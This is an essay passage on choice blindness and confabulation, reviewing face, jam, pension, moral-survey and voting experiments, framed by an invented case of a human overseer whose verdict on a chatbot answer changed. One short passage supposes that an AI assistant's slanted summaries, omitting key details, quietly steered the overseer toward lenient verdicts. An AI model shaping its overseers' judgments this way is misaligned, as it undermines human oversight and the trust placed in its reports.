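# Choice blindness and the reasons people give for changed verdicts

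## What does a person claim when explaining a changed verdict?

In psychology, choice blindness means accepting a false record of one's own choice without objection. *How Something Can Be Said About Telling More Than We Can Know* (Johansson et al., 2006) describes people who fail to notice that the option in front of them is not the one they picked, and who still give reasons for picking it. The finding bears on how well people know why they think what they think, which psychologists and philosophers have debated for decades. That question now has practical importance for the oversight of AI. Organisations employ overseers to judge an AI system's output or conduct, and measure the system against their verdicts. When an overseer's verdict on the same case changes, somebody has to find out why, and the obvious first step is to ask the overseer.

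In an invented case, a company runs a public chatbot under a rule that it must not give medical advice. In March, an overseer reads an answer in which the chatbot told a user the usual maximum daily dose of a common painkiller, and she marks it unacceptable. Over the following months, she works with an AI assistant, a separate program that summarises cases for her and suggests how the rules apply. In September, she reviews the same answer again and marks it acceptable. An auditor compares the two records and asks her why they differ. She says, "I now read the rule differently."

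### Four claims in one sentence

Her explanation contains at least four claims. She accepts that her verdict changed. She implies that in March she read the rule differently, presumably as a ban on any statement about doses. She gives her present reason, which is that she now reads the rule as banning only advice fitted to a particular patient. And because she is answering a "why" question, she implies to the auditor that the new reading reversed her verdict.

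Any of these claims can be false without making the others false, and most of them can be true alone. Suppose the only true claim is that the verdict changed. In March she never consulted the rule and failed the answer because she thought the figure was too high. In September the assistant's summary left the figure out, so she noticed nothing wrong. If she graded ten new answers about doses today, she would fail them all under the old strict reading. The new reading played no part in any of this except as something she told the auditor.

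Or suppose she is right only about March. She read the rule strictly then and still does, but she clicked "acceptable" by mistake in September. When she is shown the record, she offers a reading that would explain it. She could also be right only about the present. She reads the rule loosely now, but she did in March too, and a software fault attached her "unacceptable" to the wrong answer.

The causal claim is less independent, since it can be true only if the verdict changed. But it can be true even if she is wrong about what she thought in March and why she holds the verdict now. The new reading may have changed her verdict in September even if it replaced a different view from the one she remembers. By the time of the interview, she may also hold the verdict for another reason, such as the dose being printed on the packet. Philosophers distinguish what first produces a belief from what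 later sustains it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* compares a sustaining reason to the rope that holds up a hanging plant.

Each claim also needs its own evidence. The record of her earlier verdict, with any reasons she wrote at the time, can usually establish whether the verdict changed and may show how she read the rule in March. New test cases can show how she reads it now, but neither source shows what caused her verdict to change.

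### What might have turned the verdict

The company may have revised the rule, or the overseer may have revised her own working version of it. People refine their criteria as they grade AI outputs, which Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) call "criteria drift" in *Who Validates the Validators?*. Or a colleague may have given her a good argument, that every packet carries the same figure and a ban on advice can hardly cover what the manufacturer prints on the box.

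The assistant's summaries may have been slanted. If it described such answers as "general information" for six months, and left out that this user had mentioned drinking heavily, she could have drifted to a lenient verdict without encountering any argument.

Fatigue is another possible explanation, and the overseer could have been tired on either date. A tired overseer may pass an answer without much scrutiny, or fail it to be on the safe side. The March verdict may therefore be the one that needs explaining, though it is easy to assume that it is the September one.

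A person's verdict on a close case may also vary by chance from day to day. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, found only moderate consistency when scientists rated an unchanged research idea twice, and could not tell which of several explanations was right. If the overseer would pass the answer on half of all days, independently each time, she will contradict herself on half of all pairs of days. Even if she would pass it nine days in ten, she will contradict herself on 18% of pairs (2 × 0.9 × 0.1, since either verdict can come first). Her verdict could therefore change between March and September even if nothing about her had changed, and she could still give a decent reason for whichever verdict she reached.

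The auditor cares which of these it was because the remedies differ. If the rule changed, the March label is out of date, and so are others like it. If the summaries were slanted, the September labels are suspect, along with every other case she judged with the assistant's help. If she was tired, she needs shorter shifts. If the case was close, a second reader would help more than an explanation. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (2026) describes a working system in which a human reviewer and an AI judge label the same conversations independently. When the quality measures slip, the operators can look for the cause in both the human raters and the AI judge, without assuming beforehand which is at fault.

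The overseer is worth asking even when there are logs, because she was there and the logs may hold only two verdicts and perhaps a line of notes. She may know that a memo went round in June, or that someone talked her out of the strict reading over lunch. Asking takes five minutes. She will also be applying the rule again tomorrow, so her current reading is useful even if it doesn't explain what happened in September.

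### Justifying reasons and causes

A justifying reason is a consideration that supports the verdict, whether or not it produced it. A cause is what produced the verdict. One rough test for a cause, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from the philosopher Kevin McCain, is whether a change in one thing would bring a regular change in the other, setting aside redundant causes. For the overseer, the test is whether the answer would go back to "unacceptable" if the new reading were removed and everything else stayed the same. Redundant causes are an exception because the new reading and the slanted summary might each have been enough to produce the verdict, in which case removing only one of them would not change it.

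A sound reason may fail this test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* gives the example of a government that taxes sugary drinks. The tax may well reduce child obesity, which is a good reason for it, but the government may have introduced it because some of its members own shares in a company that sells low-sugar drinks. That motive doesn't weaken the obesity argument, and nobody could discover it by examining the argument. Donald Davidson made the general point in 1963 that people sometimes have good grounds for doing something but do it for a different reason. Speaks (2004) quotes the passage in lecture notes on *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"*.

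Verdicts are closer to beliefs than to actions, but the same gap exists for beliefs. In an example by Keith Lehrer, a lawyer believes a client innocent of the last of eight murders because of a card reading. The lawyer then goes back over the evidence and finds a long, complicated argument that does show the client's innocence. But the crimes are so horrible, and the wish to have caught the culprit so strong, that the argument could never have produced the belief; only faith in the cards does. Lehrer thought the argument could still give the lawyer knowledge. Alvin Goldman disagreed, arguing that the cards alone determine the belief. Whichever view is right, a lawyer asked for reasons may well recite the argument, correctly and in good faith, even though it is not how the lawyer came to hold the belief.

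Asking someone for her reasons can even create them. Bondy and Carter, in *Well-Founded Belief*, discuss a person who holds a belief on bad grounds, notices good grounds that were available all along when pressed to defend it, and from then on holds the belief because of them. If that happens to the overseer in the interview, her statement of her present reasons is true by the time she finishes it, but it is still wrong about what caused her September verdict.

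Sandis (2015) argues in *Verbal Reports and 'Real' Reasons* that a person's stated reason can be real even when a hidden influence shaped the verdict. In his example, Professor Moody's moods affect how he grades essays, though he believes he grades on merit. A reference that strikes him as pedestrian in one mood strikes him as imaginative in another. Sandis holds that Moody does act on the considerations he cites, such as style or structure, and that the mood explains why he noticed them and found them weighty. Calling the mood his real reason confuses what he acted on with what disposed him to act on it.

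The overseer's case is closely parallel. Suppose six months of slanted summaries made the lenient reading seem natural, and she then passed the answer because of that reading. Her explanation would be true, since the reading did change the verdict, but it would leave out what the auditor most needs to know, which is that the summaries made the reading seem natural. Sandis also says that a stated reason is idle if the outside influence would have produced the same result whatever the person took the reason to be. The lenient reading would therefore be idle if the summaries would have led the overseer to "acceptable" with or without it.

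What the employee claimed also depends on what she thought the auditor was asking. Sandis points out that "Why did you?" can request a cause or a justification. In *Stranger than Fiction*, Bortolotti (2017) imagines a shopper, Swati, who hears it as a request to justify her choice and so doesn't try to say what led to it. An employee answering an auditor has more reason than a shopper to hear it that way, because she is answerable for the verdict. If she did, she made no causal claim, and the auditor read one into her answer.

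### Introspective access and confabulation

When she does mean to name the cause, she might know it through introspective access, which is knowledge of one's own mental processes that an outside observer could not infer from behavior. Nisbett and Wilson (1977) did much to popularize the phrase in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, where they proposed that people may have little or no direct access to their higher-order thinking. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010), they allowed that people can know their attitudes and current sensations with near certainty, and doubted only whether people can know the processes behind them.

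Introspection, as philosophers use the word, also covers only what is going on in the mind now or went on a moment ago. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, you may know that you were thinking about Montaigne on yesterday's walk, but you cannot know it by introspection alone. So the overseer may be able to introspect her present view of the rule, but she depends on memory or the record for her view in March. The cause of the change may have worked on her gradually over six months. To identify it, she depends on what she remembers of those months and on inference, and the auditor could make some of the same inferences just as well.

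People often answer questions even when they don't know the answer. Coltheart and Turner call this confabulation in *Confabulation and delusion*. In the definition that Bortolotti quotes, a person confabulates when they do not know or cannot access the answer to a question, answer it instead of saying "I don't know", and do not intend to deceive. The definition covers any question, including those that patients with damaged memories answer wrongly about their own lives. Bortolotti concentrates on everyday confabulation, in which people give an ill-grounded explanation of their own choice or attitude, unaware of key factors that produced it.

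A confabulating overseer is not lying, because she is unaware that she doesn't know why her verdict changed. Bortolotti distinguishes several ways in which the true explanation can be out of a person's reach, and all of them fit the overseer. She may have no means of learning what the summaries left out. She may know that assistants can steer people but be unwilling to believe that one steered her. Or she may find the idea too silly to consider because she read the answer herself. Keeling (2018) argues in *Confabulation and rational obligations for self-knowledge* that people confabulate because they want to have met an obligation to explain their attitudes knowledgeably. An audit interview puts considerable pressure on the overseer to meet that obligation.

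A confabulated reason can also be a good one. Bortolotti's Freya picks a nightgown because it is on her right, without realising it, and says she picked it because it is softer, which it is. Softness is a fair reason for choosing the nightgown, but it is not why she chose it. Similarly, the lenient reading of the medical rule could be correct, well argued and something the company ought to adopt, yet irrelevant to what happened in September. Bortolotti's definition of confabulation also doesn't require the explanation to be false, since a person without the relevant evidence can hit on the truth by accident. The overseer might correctly guess that the new reading changed her verdict and still have confabulated.

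## What happens when people are asked to explain a choice they did not make?

Confabulation is hard to catch in ordinary life because an outsider seldom knows the true explanation either. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) avoided this problem with a card trick. They let people choose between two photographs, secretly handed them the one they had turned down, and asked why they had picked it. Since the experimenters knew which photograph each person had chosen, they could be sure some of the answers were wrong.

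### The card trick

A participant looked at two photographs of women's faces and pointed to the one they found more attractive. The experimenter laid both photographs face down and slid the chosen one across the table. The participant picked it up and, on some rounds, explained the choice while looking at it.

Each of the 120 participants went through 15 pairs this way. In the seventh, tenth and fourteenth pairs, each photograph had a second card behind it showing the other face. The experimenter slid over this second card and covered the original with a sleeve, so the participant picked up the face they had just rejected. This took about two seconds. Participants explained these three choices and three others in which the experimenter had not switched the faces.

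The team excluded two participants who noticed the trick immediately because the experimenter fumbled it. The other 118 went through 354 swaps in total and objected on the spot to 46 of them, or 13%. Participants had two seconds, five seconds or unlimited time to look at each pair. Even those with unlimited time and faces that looked little alike objected to no more than 27% of the swaps.

At the end, the experimenters asked a series of increasingly pointed questions and finally described the trick. Anyone who now said they had noticed something of the kind could sort through their photographs and pick out the suspicious ones. The experimenters gave credit for a correct pick even if the person had also picked out photographs that nobody had swapped. On this generous count, participants detected 26% of the swaps, either at the time or afterwards. Before learning about the trick, 84% of those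 who had detected nothing said they would notice if someone switched the faces in an experiment like this one. (Whether some of the silent ones had noticed and kept quiet is a dispute of its own.)

### Why the published figures differ

The 13% covers objections made on the spot, and the 26% adds those that came out under questioning. Both figures include swaps that came after a participant had already caught one. Catching a swap makes people watch the next card closely, so Johansson and colleagues also calculated a rate that leaves out every swap after a person's first detection. This corrected rate is significantly lower, but they published it only in a bar graph, with no overall number. Two of their pilot studies, which used faces on a computer screen, give some idea of the size of the correction. It lowered the detection rate from 32% to 20% in one and from 37% to 29% in the other.

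An invented example shows how much the detection rate depends on how it is counted. Ten people go through three swaps each. Eight never notice anything, and two catch the second and third swaps. Together they detect four of 30 swaps, or 13%. Leaving out the third swap for the two who were already suspicious gives two of 28, or 7%. Counting people instead of swaps gives 20%.

Later writers sometimes confuse the percentage of participants who detect a swap with the percentage of swaps detected. McLaughlin and Somerville (2013), in *Choice blindness in financial decision making*, summarise the earlier research as finding that 20 to 35% of participants detect the manipulation, although the 13% and 26% in the original paper are percentages of swaps. The right figure depends on the purpose. An auditor who shows an unsuspecting overseer a single wrong record should probably use the corrected rate,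 because no earlier swap has made the overseer suspicious.

### The reasons people gave

One man, holding a photograph of a woman he had not chosen, said he would rather have approached her at a bar than the other woman. "I like earrings!" he added. Only the woman in the photograph he was holding wore earrings, so they cannot explain his original choice. A woman in the same experiment explained her choice by saying "Because she was smiling" while holding a photograph of someone solemn. Her reason fit the face she had originally chosen, even though she had accepted the other one as her choice.

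*Choice Blindness* (Johansson, 2006), a doctoral thesis that reprints the experiment, reports how often people gave each kind of explanation. After a swap, about 13% of explanations mentioned something that only the swapped-in face had, and 11% could only have been about the original choice. Raters had to agree unanimously before placing an explanation in either group. The remaining three quarters would fit both faces (a nice shape to the face, more personality) or gave hardly any reason. The chart labels most of these as forms of confabulation, but their wording doesn't establish whether they were. Strictly, then, only the 13% show people giving a reason that could not have applied to their original choice.

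Even the earrings example is open to some doubt, because the man may have taken "why" as a request to justify the choice, as Bortolotti's shopper did, and answered honestly about the face in front of him.

The team then compared these explanations with those for choices that nobody had tampered with. Raters who did not know which were which scored each explanation from 1 to 5 for certainty, detail and emotion, and found no difference on any of the three. The averages were all between 3.1 and 3.5, so the scores were not similar simply because everyone was bored and gave flat answers. People were no more likely to laugh or to give no reason after a swap. They questioned their own motives more often ("Why did I choose her? She looks very masculine!"), but only in about 5% of the explanations.

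The explanations were also very short, averaging 33 characters for real choices and 38 for swapped ones, about the length of "she has nice eyes and a kind smile". Explanations that short leave little room for a difference to show.

In 2006, Johansson et al. analysed how a new set of 80 people explained real and swapped choices. In one condition, the experimenter asked why they had made the choice and then kept quiet, and the answers averaged 20 words. In the other, the experimenter nodded, said "yes, yes" and asked what else they had thought of, for up to a minute, and the average rose to 97 words. After dropping the swaps that people had detected and some unusable recordings, the team had 228 explanations of real choices and 163 of swapped ones.

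This time the researchers counted words instead of relying on raters' impressions. They measured certainty by counting hedges such as "perhaps" and "I suppose", along with pauses of more than half a second. They measured specificity by counting nouns and rare words, and by how much of the talk was about the choice. They measured emotion by counting positive and negative adjectives. They also compared the length of the answers and the complexity of the language, on the theory that inventing a reason is harder than remembering one. Some markers came from research on lying, such as how often people say "I".

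The researchers found two differences, both in the long answers. Nouns made up 8.9% of the words after real choices and 7.8% after swaps, while positive adjectives made up 4.7% and 3.7% respectively. Neither difference appeared in the 2005 explanations. With more than 30 measures, one or two would be expected to pass the usual 5% test by chance, and neither difference is significant after a standard correction for this. The same methods found more than twenty differences between men's and women's explanations, so they were able to detect differences. The gap in positive adjectives might also arise because people talking for a minute about a face they didn't prefer have fewer nice things to say about it.

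Johansson et al. concede that failing to find a difference does not prove there is none. But before the first experiment, they had expected huge differences, which would have been hard to miss.

### Jam, tea and pensions

Carelessness about photographs of strangers might explain the earlier results. In *Magic at the marketplace*, Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2010) tried the trick with jam and tea at a supermarket in Lund, Sweden, where they posed as consultants checking the quality of the shop's products. They built jars with a lid at each end and a different product in each half. A customer tasted two jams or smelled two teas and chose one, while an experimenter quietly turned the jars upside down. When the customer went to try the chosen one again, the jar held the other product at the top, and the customer explained what was better about it.

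The 180 customers objected at once to about 14% of the swaps. The total rises to about a third if it includes swaps that customers said afterwards they had noticed, and those where they only remarked that the second taste seemed stronger or sweeter. Even when the swap was between cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit jam, or between mango tea and tea that smelled of Pernod, customers objected immediately to no more than a fifth of the swaps and detected fewer than half in any way. Yet those who missed the swap rated the two samples as easy to tell apart, and they were as confident in their choice as customers who had received the right jar.

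Half of the customers knew they would take the chosen product home, so their choice had a real but small consequence. Hall and colleagues expected this to make customers more attentive, but the gift made no difference to detection for jam, and for tea the detection rate was lower with a gift (20%) than without one (46%). People may complain less to someone who is giving them a present, or some of those without a gift may have claimed to notice more than they did. The researchers lean towards the second explanation.

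McLaughlin and Somerville studied a more important decision, how to invest a pension. They gave 98 people in Ireland realistic brochures from fictional pension companies and asked them to divide their contributions among three to six funds. People spent nearly five minutes on each portfolio. The experimenters then displayed it on a screen and asked them to explain why they had chosen each fund. Before displaying the portfolio in the second of five rounds, they replaced one fund with a similar one. In the fourth round, they replaced one with a fund of a very different risk level.

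Participants detected 24.5% of the similar swaps and 33.8% of the dissimilar ones. The session ended as soon as anyone detected a swap, so people who noticed an earlier one never reached the fourth round. If we assume that they would have caught the dissimilar swap too, its detection rate rises to 50%. The overall rate is between 28.5% and 37.2%, depending on that assumption. Each extra minute spent on a portfolio was associated with a 4-point higher chance of detection, and each extra correct answer on a short test of financial knowledge with an 8-point higher chance, but people who already had a pension were less likely to notice. No money was at stake, and McLaughlin and Somerville think this limits what we can learn from the choices.

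In the pension study, raters classed only 20% of the 115 explanations people gave after undetected swaps as confabulation. One person who had chosen a low-risk fund of American and European bonds praised the boom in Asia. But 62% of the explanations described the original choice. Another person who had chosen the bond fund said, "I picked the Futura Biotech because it was based with European government bonds." This person used the name shown on the screen but gave a reason that came from the fund they had actually picked.

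That 62% is probably somewhat high. The raters tended not to call an explanation a confabulation when a detail could fit either fund, and they agreed with one another only moderately well. Even so, the result is very different from the one with faces, where most explanations could not be traced to either photograph. People who spend five minutes reading about funds have reasons to remember, and many seem to have repeated those reasons without checking that the fund on the screen was the one they had chosen.

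### Are explanations of real choices made up too?

In 2005, Johansson and colleagues offered a "radical reading" of their results. If people explain a choice they never made in just the way they explain one they did, perhaps they make up both explanations. Confabulation would then be the norm, and truthful reporting would need to be argued for. Johansson argued more firmly in the thesis that the similarity casts doubt on the origin of ordinary explanations as well. In a reply to critics published with the 2006 analysis, the team more cautiously claimed only that people may sometimes confabulate about some kinds of decision, and treated the larger idea as a hypothesis for further experiments.

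They were right to be careful, because similar wording does not show a similar origin. There are only so many things to say about a face. Someone who remembers being struck by a woman's eyes will say that she has nice eyes, and so will someone who is looking at the card for something to say. We should expect the two sets of explanations to look much alike whether or not people make up the ordinary ones, so the similarity is little evidence either way.

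Lies are a useful comparison because they certainly differ in origin from honest statements. To show how small such differences tend to be, Johansson et al. cite research in which untrained people could tell the two apart from the words at only about chance level, and finely tuned software was right only 60 to 65% of the time. The same research counts against the radical reading, because nobody would conclude from those numbers that honest people are making things up.

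A shared origin wouldn't make the ordinary explanations false, either. Suppose everybody explains a choice by looking at the card and naming whatever they like about it. This gives the wrong answer after a swap, but when there is no swap, they are looking at the face they chose, with the same tastes they had when they chose it, so what they name may well be what drew them to it. Such an explanation could be true even though it might still count as confabulation.

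There is also direct evidence that people do not make up all their reasons. The woman who said "Because she was smiling" was remembering something about her original choice, and so, it seems, were many of the people with pension funds. If people can remember a reason for their choice while looking at the wrong face, they probably sometimes give remembered reasons when looking at the right one.

In a commentary printed with Johansson et al., the psychologists James Moore and Patrick Haggard raised a different objection, that the experiment creates the confabulation it finds. They argued that people care little which of two strangers is prettier, so when the wrong card arrives, it is easier to find a reason for it than to accept that pointing at one face somehow produced the other. They suggested testing moral decisions instead, which experimenters have since done. The team replied that many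 people have strong opinions about attractiveness, and that choosing between faces is at least more lifelike than much of the laboratory research on intention, in which people watch a clock and move a finger.

Moore and Haggard argue that people generally know what they are doing when they act, but they allow that confabulation about the reasons for acting is more common. This concession matters to an auditor, who already has the verdict on file and wants the reasons for it.

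The radical reading goes beyond the evidence, but the evidence does support a more modest conclusion, that sounding sure, detailed and sincere doesn't make an explanation more likely to be accurate. Suppose an auditor interviews 100 overseers, and 90% of the accurate explanations and 90% of the made-up ones sound fluent. If 20 of the 100 are made up, then 18 of the 90 fluent ones are made up, which is 20%. If 70 are made up, then 63 of the 90 are, which is 70%. In both cases, the proportion of made-up explanations is the same among the fluent ones as among all 100, so fluency doesn't help the auditor judge which are accurate. The auditor needs to know the overall proportion of made-up explanations, and swap experiments can't provide it because the experimenter arranges for the choice and the explanation not to match.

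A more basic difference between these experiments and the overseer's interview is that in a swap, the experimenter changes the record and the person's verdict stays the same. The man with the earrings had not changed his mind when he got the card, and nobody asked him to explain a change. The overseer's verdict on the painkiller answer did change between March and September, and the auditor wants to know what changed it. The experiments show that people can give fluent reasons for a choice they did not make, but not that the reasons people give for a real change are false.

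The choice blindness findings apply directly to one version of her case, in which she passed the answer both times but a software fault recorded her March verdict as "unacceptable". The auditor shows her the two verdicts and asks why she changed her mind. Like the participants who were handed the photograph they had not chosen, she is being asked to explain a choice she did not make. She has also had six months to forget her real choice, while they had about two seconds. She may well explain, sincerely and in detail, a change that never happened. The auditor should check that the March record is correct before asking her anything.

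## Will people argue for moral and political positions they did not hold?

Moore and Haggard suggested testing moral decisions because people care more about those than about the looks of strangers. An overseer's verdict is also more like a moral opinion than a preference for a face, because she applies a rule and may have to defend her decision. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, tested moral opinions with a paper survey that reversed the meaning of some statements after people had rated them.

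### The self-transforming survey

The researchers approached people walking through a park, and 160 of them agreed to fill in a short survey. It had 12 statements on two pages, and participants rated each from 1 ("completely disagree") to 9 ("completely agree"). For 81 participants, the statements were about general moral principles, such as whether a society should put its citizens' welfare above their personal integrity. The other 79 rated statements about issues then in the Swedish news.

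The survey was on a clipboard. The original statements on the first page were printed on a lightly glued slip of paper, which hid another set with two of the statements reversed. When participants folded the page over the back of the clipboard to reach the second page, the slip stuck to a patch of stronger glue and stayed there. When they turned back, their own marks were next to the hidden statements. One original statement was that large-scale government surveillance of e-mail and internet traffic "ought to be forbidden" as a means of fighting crime and terrorism. The hidden version replaced "forbidden" with "permitted", so anyone who had strongly agreed with a ban now appeared to be strongly in favour of surveillance.

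The experimenter asked participants to read aloud and explain three of their answers, including the two reversed ones. After each statement, the experimenter summed up the answer ("so you do agree that...") to make sure participants understood what the rating implied. Participants could easily object by saying they had ticked the wrong box, which is a common mistake.

Participants corrected 33.8% of the reversed principles and 48.6% of the reversed issues on the spot. Including reversals that they said afterwards had felt wrong raises the figures to 44.4% and 50.0%. These figures exclude ratings of 5, because reversing a statement doesn't change a neutral answer. Almost nobody suspected a trick, and those who objected usually assumed they had misread the statement or marked the wrong end of the scale. Each participant faced two reversals, and 69% accepted at least one.

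The people who accepted a reversal had not been indifferent. Their original ratings on the nine-point scale averaged 2.8 or 7.2, depending on which side they were on, so a typical reversal moved a rating by 4.4 points.

Some of the pairs are not strict opposites, though. In one statement, harbouring immigrants whom the government had ordered to leave was "morally deplorable", and in the hidden version it was "morally commendable". Someone who thinks it is neither could disagree with both and would have no reason to object to the switch. If this explained much of the result, people should have corrected fewer of these pairs than of the strict opposites, such as the pair on surveillance, but Hall and colleagues found no difference in correction rates between the individual statements.

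### How they argued

A person might accept a reversed statement out of politeness and then return to their original view when explaining it. To check for this, the researchers transcribed the explanations and removed the experimenter's words and any explicit mention of which way the rating went. Three raters who did not know the original answer then used the same nine-point scale to judge, from the argument alone, how strongly the speaker agreed or disagreed with the statement.

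The raters' scores correlated at 0.71 with the participants' marks for accepted reversals, where each mark was read as a rating of the reversed statement, and at 0.59 for untouched answers. People therefore argued for the false position about as strongly as the mark on the page implied. The researchers counted an argument as supporting the reversed position only if all three raters placed it on that side. By this test, 53% of participants argued unequivocally against their original view at least once.

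People with stronger ratings corrected more of the reversals, but 31.4% of reversed ratings at the ends of the scale (1 or 9) still went uncorrected. It isn't clear that strong opinions helped, because the trick also moved stronger ratings further, turning a 9 into the equivalent of a 1 but a 6 into only a 4. Politically active people who rated issues caught more of the reversals than politically active people who rated principles. How strong people said their moral opinions were in general did not predict whether they would notice, and neither did age, gender or time spent on the survey. Asking overseers how firm their principles are therefore can't tell an auditor which of them would catch a false record.

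Hall and colleagues resist the conclusion that people never really held an opinion if they will argue against it minutes later, because it would mean that about half of Swedes have no real opinion on the most prominent moral issues of the day. They also doubt that the rating scale simply failed to capture what people thought, since the arguments people gave fitted the reversed ratings so well.

Choice blindness also seems to pose a difficulty for Jonathan Haidt's theory that people reach moral judgments by quick intuition and construct the reasons afterwards. The theory can explain why people make up reasons for a reversed statement, but it also implies that the statement should have felt wrong to them. *Is the Emotional Dog Blind to Its Choices?* reports a test of this idea. Participants judged whether certain acts were wrong, then reread some of the descriptions and saw the opposite answer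 presented as theirs. Half saw it while rereading and half only afterwards, when their intuition should already have told them what they thought. The second group rejected the false answer no more often than the first.

In *People Can Be Tricked into Reversing Their Opinions on Morality*, Corbyn reported that the psychologist Tania Lombrozo called the experiment creative and careful. Lombrozo wanted to see it repeated with a more diverse group and with judgments that people live by, such as whether it is wrong to eat meat.

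### Voters in Sweden, Argentina and the United States

Late in Sweden's 2010 general election campaign, Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (*How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, 2013) asked voters how they intended to vote and had them rate 12 policies that divided the left and right coalitions, such as higher petrol taxes. While each of 113 voters did this, the experimenter secretly filled in a second sheet with answers that favoured the other side, then stuck it over the voter's own.

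The second sheet changed an average of 6.8 answers. Voters explained about four of these and corrected 22% of the ones they explained. The experimenter then added up the answers with them. For 92% of the voters, the total favoured the coalition they had not planned to support, and all of these voters accepted it as their own.

Finally, the voters marked their voting intention again on a 100 mm line. Their marks had moved an average of 15.9 mm towards the false total, compared with 1.7 mm among 47 voters whose answers were unaltered. Ten percent switched sides, 19% went from decided to undecided, and 6% went from undecided to decided. The researchers report that 48% were open to changing coalition, but this includes 12% who were undecided both before and after, so about 35% changed position. The experimenters revealed the trick straight afterwards, so the shifts may not have lasted until election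 day.

In *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (2017), Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues repeated the procedure in Buenos Aires shortly before the 2015 presidential runoff, with three trained magicians as experimenters. The 56 participants detected 40% of the altered answers they discussed. But none of those with a preferred candidate switched, even after seeing a total that favoured the rival.

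In an online version, the software moved two answers just across the midpoint of the scale for each of 2,472 people. They wanted to change 45% of the moved answers, compared with about 7% of the others. The researchers then told them that, according to a complex algorithm, their views were closer to those of the candidate they opposed. Voting intentions changed for 5% of them and for 3.9% of a control group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

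Part of the contrast with Sweden may come from how the researchers measured voting intentions. The Swedes marked a line, which picks up small shifts, while the Argentines named a candidate. But this can't be the whole explanation, because if one Argentine in ten had been ready to switch sides, as in Sweden, the chance of finding no switchers in a group of 50 would have been less than 1%.

When the magicians asked people why they had not switched, they mainly said that they felt too strongly to vote for the other party or that the questions had left out what mattered to them. About half of the Swedes who did not switch also cited their ideology or how they had voted before. Voters can apparently accept several false answers about policy as their own and still keep their political allegiance.

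The online experiment also gives some idea of which opinions are hard to swap. Government supporters were better than opposition voters at catching altered answers about social programmes and the distribution of wealth, which were central to their politics. Opposition voters were better at catching altered answers about accusations of corruption against the government. When people accepted an altered answer, they were a little less confident in it than in comparable unaltered answers (74 against 80 on a 100-point scale), so some of them may have sensed that something was wrong.

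In *Depolarizing American voters* (2020), Strandberg, Olson and colleagues altered people's answers to make their views look moderate instead of reversing them. In New York in 2016, they asked people to compare Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump on 12 traits, such as "experienced" and "diplomatic". For 69 people, they secretly moved most of the one-sided answers towards the middle. These participants corrected only 12% of the altered answers they discussed. When told that most of their answers were "open-minded" and asked why, 94% justified the description. "I guess I fall somewhere in the middle," said one who had favoured Clinton. Yet the participants still rated the two candidates' competence as far apart as a control group did.

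The researchers acknowledge that "open-minded" is a compliment, and people might have disputed a less flattering label such as "wishy-washy". In an online version with 405 people in the experimental group, participants corrected 41% of the altered answers, with nearly identical rates among Clinton and Trump supporters. One possible reason for the increase from 12% is that people have seen software lose or garble answers but don't expect a paper form to change. If that is right, an overseer who sees a false verdict on a screen may be more likely to question it than the people in the park were.

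### A week later

Until 2018, the researchers at Lund had told people about the trick soon after playing it. In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) waited a week to do so. They also compared people who explained the false answers with people who only acknowledged them.

In the first of two experiments, 140 people recruited on a university campus rated 12 political proposals on a tablet by marking a line from "completely disagree" to "completely agree". The experimenter then went over four of the answers with them, two of which the software had moved to the other side of the midpoint. Participants read each of these proposals aloud and said where the mark was and what it meant. Half of them also had to explain why they held that view. They could change any answer, and they changed about half of the false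 ones. They rated the same proposals again on paper a few minutes later, and once more after about a week. The second experiment repeated the procedure with 232 people.

People's later ratings moved towards a false answer if they had accepted it, but stayed close to their original view if they had corrected it. The table gives the approximate shift, on a 100 mm scale, for accepted false answers in the two experiments combined.

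| | A few minutes later | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| Only acknowledged the answer | 20 mm | 10 mm |
| Also explained it | 30 mm | 20 mm |

In many of these shifts, people changed sides. After a week, 41% of the ratings on altered answers in the first experiment and 47% in the second were still across the midpoint from the person's original view, compared with 12% and 17% for unaltered answers.

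Ratings made after a few minutes may partly reflect a wish to be consistent with what people had just told the experimenter. That wish is less likely to explain ratings made a week later, after people had gone back to their usual friends and news. Strandberg and colleagues think people work out their attitudes partly from what they believe they have said before, much as they would work out someone else's. Someone who faintly remembers their original answer but has also seen a mark on the other side of the scale may settle somewhere in between. The researchers regard this as a reasonable response to misleading evidence.

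When people accepted a false answer, explaining it seems to have added about 10 mm to the shift, but that figure may overstate the effect. In both experiments, people who had to explain their answers corrected more of the false ones (53% against 44%, and 56% against 46%). The gap was not statistically significant in the researchers' models, but if it is real, explaining helps some people realise that the answer isn't theirs. Those who still accept it may then be the ones with weaker views, who would be easier to move anyway. Across all altered answers, corrected or not, explaining added only about 3 mm to the shift a few minutes later, which was not distinguishable from zero in either experiment.

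In the second experiment, people in the explaining group spoke for anywhere from 36 seconds to over four minutes. Among those who accepted the false answer, people who spoke longer did not shift measurably further towards it, though one might expect them to if the arguments themselves change people's minds. When people corrected the answer, however, those who took longer did move slightly towards it. The researchers had noticed that these people often began defending the answer before backtracking, but people who were less sure of their view may also have taken longer to object.

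In *Exploring the Mechanism of Choice Blindness*, Olson, Artenie and colleagues tested whether people have to be deceived for their views to change. Their 145 students answered questions about avoiding unpleasant experiences and then explained three answers. One group explained their real answers, another explained altered answers that they took to be their own, and a third explained altered answers that they knew were hypothetical. A week later, both groups that had explained altered answers had moved towards them. The researchers found no large difference between these two groups, but with about 50 students in each, they could have missed a moderate one. They suggest that believing an answer is one's own and explaining it may each separately change a person's view.

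Most recently, McKay, Hall and colleagues (2025) extended this work to religion. In the three studies reported in *I once was blind*, they reversed people's answers to questions such as whether there is life after death. The manipulation shifted later religious attitudes by more than one standard deviation, a large effect for a psychology experiment. Religious participants were no less likely than atheists to notice the reversals.

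### When an interview changes the verdict

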